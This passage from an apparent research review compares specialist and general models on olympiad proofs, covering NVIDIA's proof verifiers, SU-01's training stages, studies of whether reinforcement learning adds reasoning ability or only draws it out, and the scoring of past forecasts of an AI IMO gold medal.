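| 256 RL | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 RL and 64 fine-tuned | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
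| 128 RL and 128 general | 1.06 billion | 13 | 140 |

Doubling the RL specialist's drafts added four points, while using slightly fewer extra tokens on drafts from the fine-tuned specialist added 24. With 128 drafts from each specialist, the system accepted proofs of 18 problems, five of which only the fine-tuned specialist had solved. Doubling the RL drafts solved just one of those five. At this budget, adding a differently trained model helped much more than sampling further from the same one, which is good evidence that extra attempts can't easily replace some effects of training.

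NVIDIA's full system combined all three checkpoints and scored 188 points on the 30 problems, eight more than the RL specialist alone. It began with 384 drafts per problem instead of 128, so its lead could come from extra compute, the mixture of models, or both.

### The choice of problems and the general checkpoint's training

NVIDIA selected the 30 problems using an earlier run of the general checkpoint, which had failed to solve ten of them and had first solved another ten in rounds 3 to 8. The other ten were easier. This selection partly explains a steep improvement over the rounds. It may also exaggerate the benefit of specialisation, because it includes problems on which the general checkpoint was unlucky the first time.

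Moshkov and colleagues also found large gains from revision in an earlier test of the general checkpoint on a different problem set. After round 1, 51 problems had no accepted proof, and by round 10 the checkpoint had accepted proofs for 44 of them. Here the checkpoint judged its own proofs, so some of the 44 accepted proofs were probably wrong.

Thirty problems is also a small sample. If two equally good checkpoints got opposite results on six problems worth seven points each, their total scores would typically differ by about 17 points. The RL specialist's final lead of 18 points could therefore be mostly luck, and the fine-tuned specialist's three-point lead is too small to be evidence that it is better.

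The largest qualification is that the general checkpoint was already well trained in mathematics. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on the model, the pretraining data included a dedicated category of mathematical text, and the long-context stage and fine-tuning also included mathematical examples. Before any fine-tuning, the base model scored 82.0% on MATH, well over twice the 2022 score of Minerva, a specialised model. NVIDIA later trained more than ten domain-specific teacher models and used their token-by-token guidance to improve the general checkpoint.

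NVIDIA's comparison therefore measures what a final stage of proof training adds to a model that can already write and check proofs. It can't show how well a model with little mathematical training would have performed with search. The negative interaction might well be positive for such a model, since eight rounds of revision achieve little if the model can't detect errors.

### What specialisation did to the verifiers

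Moshkov and colleagues also tested the checkpoints as verifiers on 300 proofs, including all 25 that the full system had accepted. Each checkpoint graded every proof eight times and accepted it only if it got full marks every time. The researchers counted a proof as correct if the three outside models gave it seven points.

| Verifier | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Factor by which a pass raises the odds of correctness |
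|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| RL specialist | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Both specialists, all 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 checks | 25.4% | 30.9% | 2.7 |

The last column divides the share of correct proofs accepted by the share of wrong ones accepted. The general checkpoint accepted seven times as many wrong proofs as the fine-tuned specialist, but it also rejected far fewer correct ones. When the researchers relaxed the rule for the two specialists to 12 of 16 checks, their error rates came close to those of the general checkpoint. Much of the difference therefore came from the specialists being stricter rather than better at detecting errors.

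Being strict about accepting proofs is still valuable in a long search, because a wrongly rejected proof usually stays in the pool and gets another revision, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Requiring both specialists to agree also helped because they made different mistakes. The RL specialist rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the fine-tuned specialist had accepted.

Some errors escaped all three checkpoints. One accepted proof received full marks in all 24 checks but zero from the outside judges, because it assumed that columns could be swapped without changing the problem, and a counterexample disproved its answer. Li and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in SU-01's failed proof of Problem 6 from IMO 2025, so this weakness isn't limited to NVIDIA's models.

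The panel of models used as outside judges also makes mistakes, and it overrated NVIDIA's proofs of Problems 3 and 6 at the 2026 IMO. The same panel graded the 30-problem comparison and supplied the reference labels for the verifier test. Its errors would matter most on hard problems, where a checkpoint could gain several points by writing persuasive but wrong proofs.

Those two IMO problems, which were at the edge of the model's ability, also took 56% of the contest run's tokens and more than half of its roughly 4,800 GPU-hours, but the system earned only two points on them. It found its proof of Problem 1 after only 5.6 million tokens.

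### SU-01 at each stage of training

SU-01 is a much smaller model. Li and colleagues tested it after each stage of training, using Google DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench and a companion set of olympiad problems with final answers. The "all proofs" column below averages the two halves of IMO-ProofBench.

| Stage | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs | All proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% | 20.0% |
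| After fine-tuning | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| After RL on final answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% | 51.0% |
| After RL on proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% | 57.6% |
| With the search loop | — | 91.0% | 49.5% | 70.2% |

Training raised the overall proof score by about 38 percentage points, and the verify-and-revise loop added another 13. This is nearly the reverse of NVIDIA's result, partly because NVIDIA began with a large model that could already prove many contest problems, while SU-01's starting model scored only 6% on the advanced ones.

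Li and colleagues didn't report a score for the starting model with the loop, so we can't tell how much search would have helped without the extra training. They also trained SU-01 on tasks like those in the loop. For about a fifth of the training prompts in the last stage of reinforcement learning, the model had to criticise and repair one of its own failed solutions. Some of the 13 points from search may therefore depend on that practice.

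The stages had different effects. Fine-tuning made final answers worse and proofs better. Reinforcement learning on final answers then improved proofs as well, although its rewards didn't depend on the argument. Rewarding whole proofs barely changed the basic score but added 13 points on the advanced half.

That last gain supports the claim that rewards for proofs matter, but the test has no control. SU-01 had 96 steps of reinforcement learning on final answers and then 104 on proofs. Another 104 steps on final answers might have produced some of the same improvement. Li and colleagues also introduced the repair tasks and the reuse of rare successful proofs at this stage, and these may also have contributed to the gain.

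Even the order of the training examples can have a large effect. In a side experiment with different fine-tuning data, the researchers sorted examples by the probability the starting model assigned them. Training on the least probable examples first gave a score of 55.8% on the final-answer test, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 24.3% for the most probable first. The number of examples or processor-hours is therefore a poor measure of how much useful mathematical training a model has had.

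#### The IMO 2025 problems

With a single response to each problem, SU-01 scored 14 points lower on IMO 2025 than it did with the loop:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| With the loop | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 35 |

An automatic system marked the single responses, using reference solutions and marking guidelines from human experts. Three olympiad gold medallists marked the loop's solutions, and the lowest of their marks counted. The score of 35 is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the 14-point gain is less certain because the automatic system could have scored the single responses too high or too low.

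The loop also raised SU-01's score on the 2026 USAMO from 15 to 35, again with different graders. This contest is newer than DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that wrote SU-01's example solutions, so memorised solutions from that model can't explain the result.

The loop could use far more computation than a single response. On the USAMO problems, the median draft was 106,000 tokens long, the median rewrite 83,000 and the median check 28,700. A run that passed after one rewrite and five checks would use about 330,000 tokens. At the limit of ten runs with 30 rounds each, a problem would use about 34 million tokens, roughly 300 times as many as a single draft.

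#### Other models with a single response

Models of similar size show how misleading final answers can be. The middle column averages four mathematics tests and one science test.

| Model | Final-answer tests | IMO-ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| SU-01 | 77.3% | 57.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 71.8% | 52.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.4% | 23.1% |

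Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched SU-01 on final answers but scored 34 points lower on proofs. The second-best model on proofs, Nemotron-Cascade 2, is a general-purpose model that was also fine-tuned on proofs. Both facts fit the view that proof training matters for small models, although the models differ in many other ways.

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model, scored 80.7% with one response at its high reasoning setting, while SU-01 scored 70.2% with the loop. SU-01's specialist training and search did not make up for GPT-5.5's advantages. Those may include proof training, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much GPT-5.5 received. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all these proofs, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

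### General and mathematical data with short and long answers

NVIDIA and the Shanghai team both started with finished reasoning models. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on either 1.3 million general questions or 300,000 mathematical ones. A larger Qwen model answered every question twice, once briefly and once with a long chain of thought, and each student model learned from one type of answer.

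These are the average scores on three sets of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, ranging from grade-school questions to the AIME:

| Parameters | General data, short answers | General data, long reasoning | Mathematical data, short answers | Mathematical data, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 36.5% | 39.7% |
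| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 66.3% | 81.3% |

For the largest model, long reasoning added 21 points with general data and 15 with mathematical data. Mathematical data added 13 points with short answers and 7 with long reasoning. Each helped less when combined with the other, as in NVIDIA's experiment, though scores near the top of a test also have less room to rise.

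Long reasoning had the larger effect, but that effect can't be attributed to inference compute alone. The student models learned long reasoning from examples 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers, so training also took more compute. The data sets also differ in size and content, and the researchers didn't match training compute between them. In models with at least 3 billion parameters, the mathematical set gave better results with less than a quarter as many examples, which suggests that its subject matter was important.

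Boizard and colleagues compared short answers with long reasoning on the general data at matched compute. For most tasks and budgets, training a larger model to answer briefly was at least as efficient as training a smaller one to reason at length. On open-ended mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model with short answers performed about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model with long reasoning, with 1.6 times less training compute. Long reasoning became competitive on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above.

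The smaller models often wasted the extra tokens on dead ends or on restating the problem. Chains of thought that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to correct ones. None of the tests required a full proof, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to systems that compete at the IMO.

The largest model also lost much less general ability from specialising in mathematics than the smallest did. On open-ended general tasks, the smallest model scored 41% after long-reasoning training on general data but only 8% after the mathematical version. The largest model scored 74% and 69%, and its two versions were practically equal on general multiple-choice questions.

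## Whether training adds mathematical ability or draws it out

The comparisons between general and specialist models measure how much mathematical training raises scores, but not where the extra correct answers come from. Training may teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, inference-time compute could replace part of the mathematical training.

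### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded attempts for correct answers and for following the requested format, and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) used these rewards to adjust the model's weights. Training lasted 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

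The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and with majority voting it reached 86.7%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens. The model began to check its own work more often, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

The curve fits equally well with the model learning to reason better or learning to use more computation, because each later point comes from a model with different weights and a longer chain of thought. One event late in training favours the second explanation. DeepSeek had limited attempts to 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the limit at step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped. The old limit had probably been reducing the model's accuracy. But the model also learned from the longer attempts, so the jump isn't purely an effect of more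 inference-time compute.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The base models were three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The problems ranged from grade-school math to the AIME.

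The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, using only those with answers a program could check. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others:

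| Checkpoint | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 821 other problems, accuracy with one attempt nearly tripled, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points, or 43 problems. Most of the gain on those problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model improved mainly on the problems it was training on.

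Reinforcement learning can cause a model to stop solving some problems because it makes successful approaches more probable at the expense of others, including some that work only rarely. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Making the trained model's output more random narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

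By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning is limited to what the base model can already do, while imitation can add new ways of reasoning.

These experiments used much less training than DeepSeek-R1-Zero received. The 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's number. Most of the other trained models in the mathematics tests had learned from grade-school and school-competition problems, so they had little chance to learn methods needed only for AIME problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether models from larger training runs would overtake the base model.

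### Lucky guesses

A base model that gets an AIME problem right once in 1,024 attempts may not have solved it, because with that many attempts it can reach the correct final answer by chance.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They removed the 12 AIME questions that looked easiest to guess, and the curves for the other 18 had much the same shape. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model answered seven correctly, with sound reasoning for five and one unclear case. The trained model answered six correctly, with sound reasoning for four. This is direct evidence that guessing doesn't explain everything, though it covers very few problems.

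Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result with a stricter measure. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

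With that many attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one bad argument. Such mistakes should help the base model most because it makes more lucky guesses, so they don't undermine the result. A judge that rejected sound but untidy reasoning would be a bigger concern, because base models often write untidily.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's chains of thought are sound. A sound chain reaches the right answer with probability *α*, and an unsound one with a lower probability *β*. With a large group of attempts, the average advantage under GRPO is

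sound chain: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

unsound chain: −*p*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* = 0.1, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.2, these come to about 1.42 and −0.16. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, even though some unsound attempts earn the reward. This may be why SU-01's proofs improved after reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers.

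The argument is compatible with the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, because there is no sound chain to reward if *p* is zero. The formula explains how a rare ability becomes common. The disagreement is about how often training reaches problems for which *p* was practically zero.

### Training that reaches new problems

Small improvements at each step of a solution can add up to what looks like a new ability. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 13% of the time, or about once in eight attempts. It can now solve a problem it would almost never have solved before, without having learned any new kind of step. The example is simplified, since real steps aren't independent and models can recover from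 mistakes, but the distinction between adding ability and drawing it out is still less clear for a long proof than for a short calculation.

Training on easier problems can also prepare a model for harder ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that calls the debate unresolved, cites a proof that the usual algorithms make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. That is true of a single problem considered alone, but practice on other problems may change the model enough that it solves that one for the first time.

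*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information and answer questions. It started with GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model than those in Yue's experiments, and left out training questions that that model always or never solved. After training, the agent solved some questions it had never solved before, and its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. But 16 attempts is a small number, and Yue's base models often needed a hundred or more to match their trained versions.

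*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools over several turns. In one category of tasks, the trained agent was slightly worse with one attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%, but four points better with 64 attempts. This is the reverse of Yue's pattern. Training may teach a model more on tasks where it has to act, read the result and act again than on short mathematics problems.

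The best-known claim that longer training expands mathematical ability comes from NVIDIA's ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training on several subjects improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on mathematics tests by an average of 15.7%. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it wasn't a base model in Yue's sense. The 15.7% is also for single attempts, so it could reflect either new ability or greater reliability. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that ProRL expanded what models could solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes fell.

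Several experiments in 2026 used easier mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly made existing solutions more reliable, though longer training could modestly improve reasoning.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that whether reinforcement learning adds ability can depend on the order of training. Applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint helped the model solve more grade-school problems, whether it had one attempt or 32. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Studies that start from a fine-tuned model may therefore find less new ability than those that start earlier. *On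 the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) instead attributes the conflicting findings to primacy bias, the tendency of early training to influence later learning too much.

The effect also appears in factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models recalled facts more often after reinforcement learning, but their lead over the versions without it narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Recalling a fact requires no new method of reasoning, so this is a clear case of training making stored knowledge easier to reach.

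### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability, a model might improve even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Early figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the researchers, were lower, at 24.6 and 15.8 points, but the gain from random rewards was still more than half the gain from correct ones.

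Rewarding wrong answers worked too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote a gain of 24.6 points for it in the later version.

Training on random rewards strengthens whatever the model already strongly prefers, even though good and bad attempts are equally likely to be rewarded. This happens because the training algorithm, GRPO, limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 85% and a limit of 20% of that value in either direction. The upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm only ever corrects falls, and random rewards push the token's probability up overall. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the corrections to rises and falls roughly cancel out.

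Qwen2.5-Math tends to write solutions in the style of Python code without running it. According to the summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference, this style is associated with better mathematical performance in these models, and random rewards made it more common. The share of code-style answers rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards, according to online notes on the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025).

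The result didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse. It is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but good evidence that pretraining had given Qwen mathematical ability that further training could draw out.

Some of the gain from training only made up for a baseline score that the prompt format had lowered. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, which the models had not learned to use. Removing the format recovered most of the loss without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the group that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak and colleagues argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least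 beat what a good prompt can achieve without training.

### Memorised test problems

Another explanation for the random-reward result is that Qwen had seen the test. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. These are the shares of problems whose missing text each model reproduced exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
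| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AMC is the multiple-choice contest that leads to the AIME. The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each question. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

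Wu and colleagues then built a clean test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them, giving partial credit for answers close to the correct value, and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of the base model's 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced little or no gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

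They conclude that memorisation explains the success of random rewards. It probably explains much of it, but arithmetic isn't a perfect control. Writing in the style of code may help with a competition problem but do little for a long calculation, so that style could have contributed to the MATH-500 gain even without memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. Its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

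*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show.

Contamination also affects Yue and colleagues' comparison. A base model that has partly memorised a solution may reproduce it once in several hundred attempts, which would raise its score when many attempts are allowed, even if it could not solve the problem itself. Qwen2.5-7B completed four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word. But the same pattern appeared with Llama, which showed little sign of memorisation, and on programming problems, where a program has to pass every test. Memorisation may exaggerate the base models' lead, but it probably did not produce all of it.

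### Small training sets and well-prepared base models

The s1 and LIMO models are further evidence that a finished model can have unused ability. LIMO started from the same chat model as s1 and needed even fewer examples, 817, whose long solutions include checking and correction. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting improvement in mathematics as great.

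A set of 817 solutions is much more likely to teach a model to write longer solutions and check them, using mathematics it already knows, than to teach it most of the algebra and number theory it needs for competition problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that an even smaller change, starting a base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A single word can't teach a model new mathematics, so the base model must already have had the ability behind that part of the gain.

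None of this makes mathematical training unnecessary. s1 and LIMO were built on Qwen models that had already been trained on a very large amount of mathematics. OctoThinker, which Wu and colleagues cite, gave Llama models mid-training on high-quality mathematical text, and they performed substantially better both before and after reinforcement learning. The Llama models needed this additional mathematical training before reinforcement learning could draw out more ability.

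An ability "already present in the base model" therefore often comes from mathematics-specific training at an earlier stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that checkpoints solving more problems within a given number of attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning, so the earlier training continues to affect performance.

### What carries over to olympiad proofs

The mathematics tests that Yue, Wen and Wu used all check only final answers, and much of the 2026 work uses grade-school problems, so these results are at best indirect evidence about the IMO. Repeating Yue's experiment with proofs would require grading hundreds of them per problem, and a grader that made even occasional mistakes would credit the base model with proofs it never found.

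AlphaProof comes closest to such a test, because Lean rules out lucky guesses. Its earlier versions couldn't match the final one even with far more search, which is the opposite of Yue's finding. AlphaProof also had far more reinforcement learning than the models Yue studied, so the result is good evidence that training on that scale can enable a model to solve problems that an earlier checkpoint can't solve with a practical amount of search.

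Natural-language proofs give less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Further training took Deep Think past a plateau that more computation hadn't overcome, and NVIDIA's fine-tuned specialist found proofs that extra attempts by the other specialist mostly missed. At realistic computing budgets, some training seems to let models find proofs that more sampling wouldn't have found.

Training matters a great deal at the IMO even when it only makes a rare success more common, because an imperfect judge has trouble picking out a rare correct proof.

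### Transfer into mathematics

If olympiad results came from general reasoning, training on other subjects should also improve mathematics. Logic-RL (2025) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It reported better results on AIME and AMC problems. But Qwen2.5 models have memorized parts of both contests, so the puzzles may have made existing mathematical knowledge easier to use instead of teaching skills that carry over.

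Other training has had less effect. In the 2026 study of tool-using agents, training models to use tools made no consistent difference on MATH-500, where the trained and untrained models scored within five points of each other. Zhou and colleagues tried three public datasets that cover programming, logic and other kinds of reasoning, and none improved performance satisfactorily across a wide range of tasks.

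The length of the examples may matter as much as their subject. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned on long answers to general questions did better at mathematics than models fine-tuned on short answers to the same questions. General training can therefore help with mathematics by teaching a model to reason at length, if the model knows enough mathematics to use the extra tokens. The tests all checked only final answers, so they don't show that logic puzzles or general questions can teach a model to write olympiad proofs.

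### Transfer out of mathematics

Zhou and colleagues measured transfer in the other direction. They compared models trained on mathematics with similar models that lacked this training, using eight tests of logic, science, common sense and other reasoning. Most of the models also had the same general conversation training, so that they could follow instructions outside mathematics. Averaging the eight scores gives these changes, in percentage points:

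| Mathematical training | Change on MATH | Average change on eight general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (DeepSeekMath) | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Continued pretraining (Rho-Math) | +17.3 | −1.3 |
| Science and mathematics questions (MAmmoTH2) | +20.6 | −0.1 |
| Short solutions in words | +10.2 | −1.2 |
| Short solutions in code | +16.0 | −0.6 |

Every method improved mathematics performance considerably, but only DeepSeekMath improved the general average. It did better on six of the eight tests, while Rho-Math did better on only four. Much of DeepSeekMath's additional training text came from outside the new mathematical corpus, so the gain in the general average may not be due entirely to mathematics.

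Training on long solutions transferred better. LIMO, trained on 817 mathematics examples, scored 10.2% higher than its starting model on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.8% higher on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO also wrote much longer answers outside mathematics. Its mathematical training had taught it to use more inference-time compute outside mathematics too, so this transfer combines the two explanations. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also improved scores on several general tests.

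*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and found that only some had also improved in other subjects. The training method may account for part of the difference. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved performance on six general tests, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced it.

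## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal and how they fared

From 2021 on, people published probabilities and dates for AI reaching olympiad level. Most of the early forecasts were too pessimistic. Many forecasters also gave their reasons, so we can check which developments they failed to foresee.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any machine-learning system would reach on the MATH benchmark by 30 June of each of the next four years. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The record was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised by how high these forecasts were. Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student and later a leader of OpenAI's IMO team, predicted only 30% for July 2025.

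In June 2022, Google's Minerva set a record of 50.3%. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress as much faster than predicted. The size of the forecasting error was partly luck, because Google published the result on the day the first forecasts came due.

A forecast of 12.7% would have seemed reasonable to someone who expected only ordinary general models, since PaLM, Minerva's starting model, scored 8.8%. Mathematical training alone raised Minerva's score above the forecast for 2024, and majority voting increased the forecast error further.

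Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the record on the MATH dataset for June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, places this at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had been slightly too optimistic. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked what the record would be by the start of 2025. The final crowd forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but by then forecasters already knew most of the answer.

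The record depended on whether the rules let a model run code. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could do so, and a reader asked Steinhardt why that result shouldn't count. Another commenter pointed to a clarification from early 2022 that excluded calculators, since a short program can try every possible answer to many contest problems.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

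Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed olympiad mathematics in November 2021. The following February, Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out their predictions:

- Christiano gave 8% to an AI built before the contest winning gold at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the students' time limits.
- He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests.
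- Yudkowsky gave more than 16% to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025".

OpenAI announced a gold medal result in July 2025. Christiano then confirmed it, and the related market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, resolved to yes.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. Under his rule, the hardest problem was usually Problem 6, which both Google's and OpenAI's systems failed to solve in 2025. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024, but this didn't count because the rule used Problem 3 instead when Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, as they were that year. AlphaProof also ran for days, which exceeded the time limit.

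### What the result says about the two forecasters

Two common scoring rules allow a comparison of the forecasts, and lower scores are better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

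| Forecast | Brier score if gold | Brier score if no gold | Log score if gold | Log score if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

Yudkowsky's forecast scored better than Christiano's by 0.14 on the Brier score and by exactly one bit on the logarithmic score, because he had given a gold medal twice the probability. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than either. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano's forecast would have scored better than Yudkowsky's by about an eighth of a bit.

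Yudkowsky had written "at least 16%", which cannot be scored without an exact number. Christiano invited him to name a higher one and, when he did not, treated the forecast as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, he would have won by two bits.

One bit of evidence is a weak guide to who understands AI better. Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if they knew nothing else and the forecasts reflected each man's whole view of AI. Christiano at first endorsed that calculation, then moved it to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to change one's view much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

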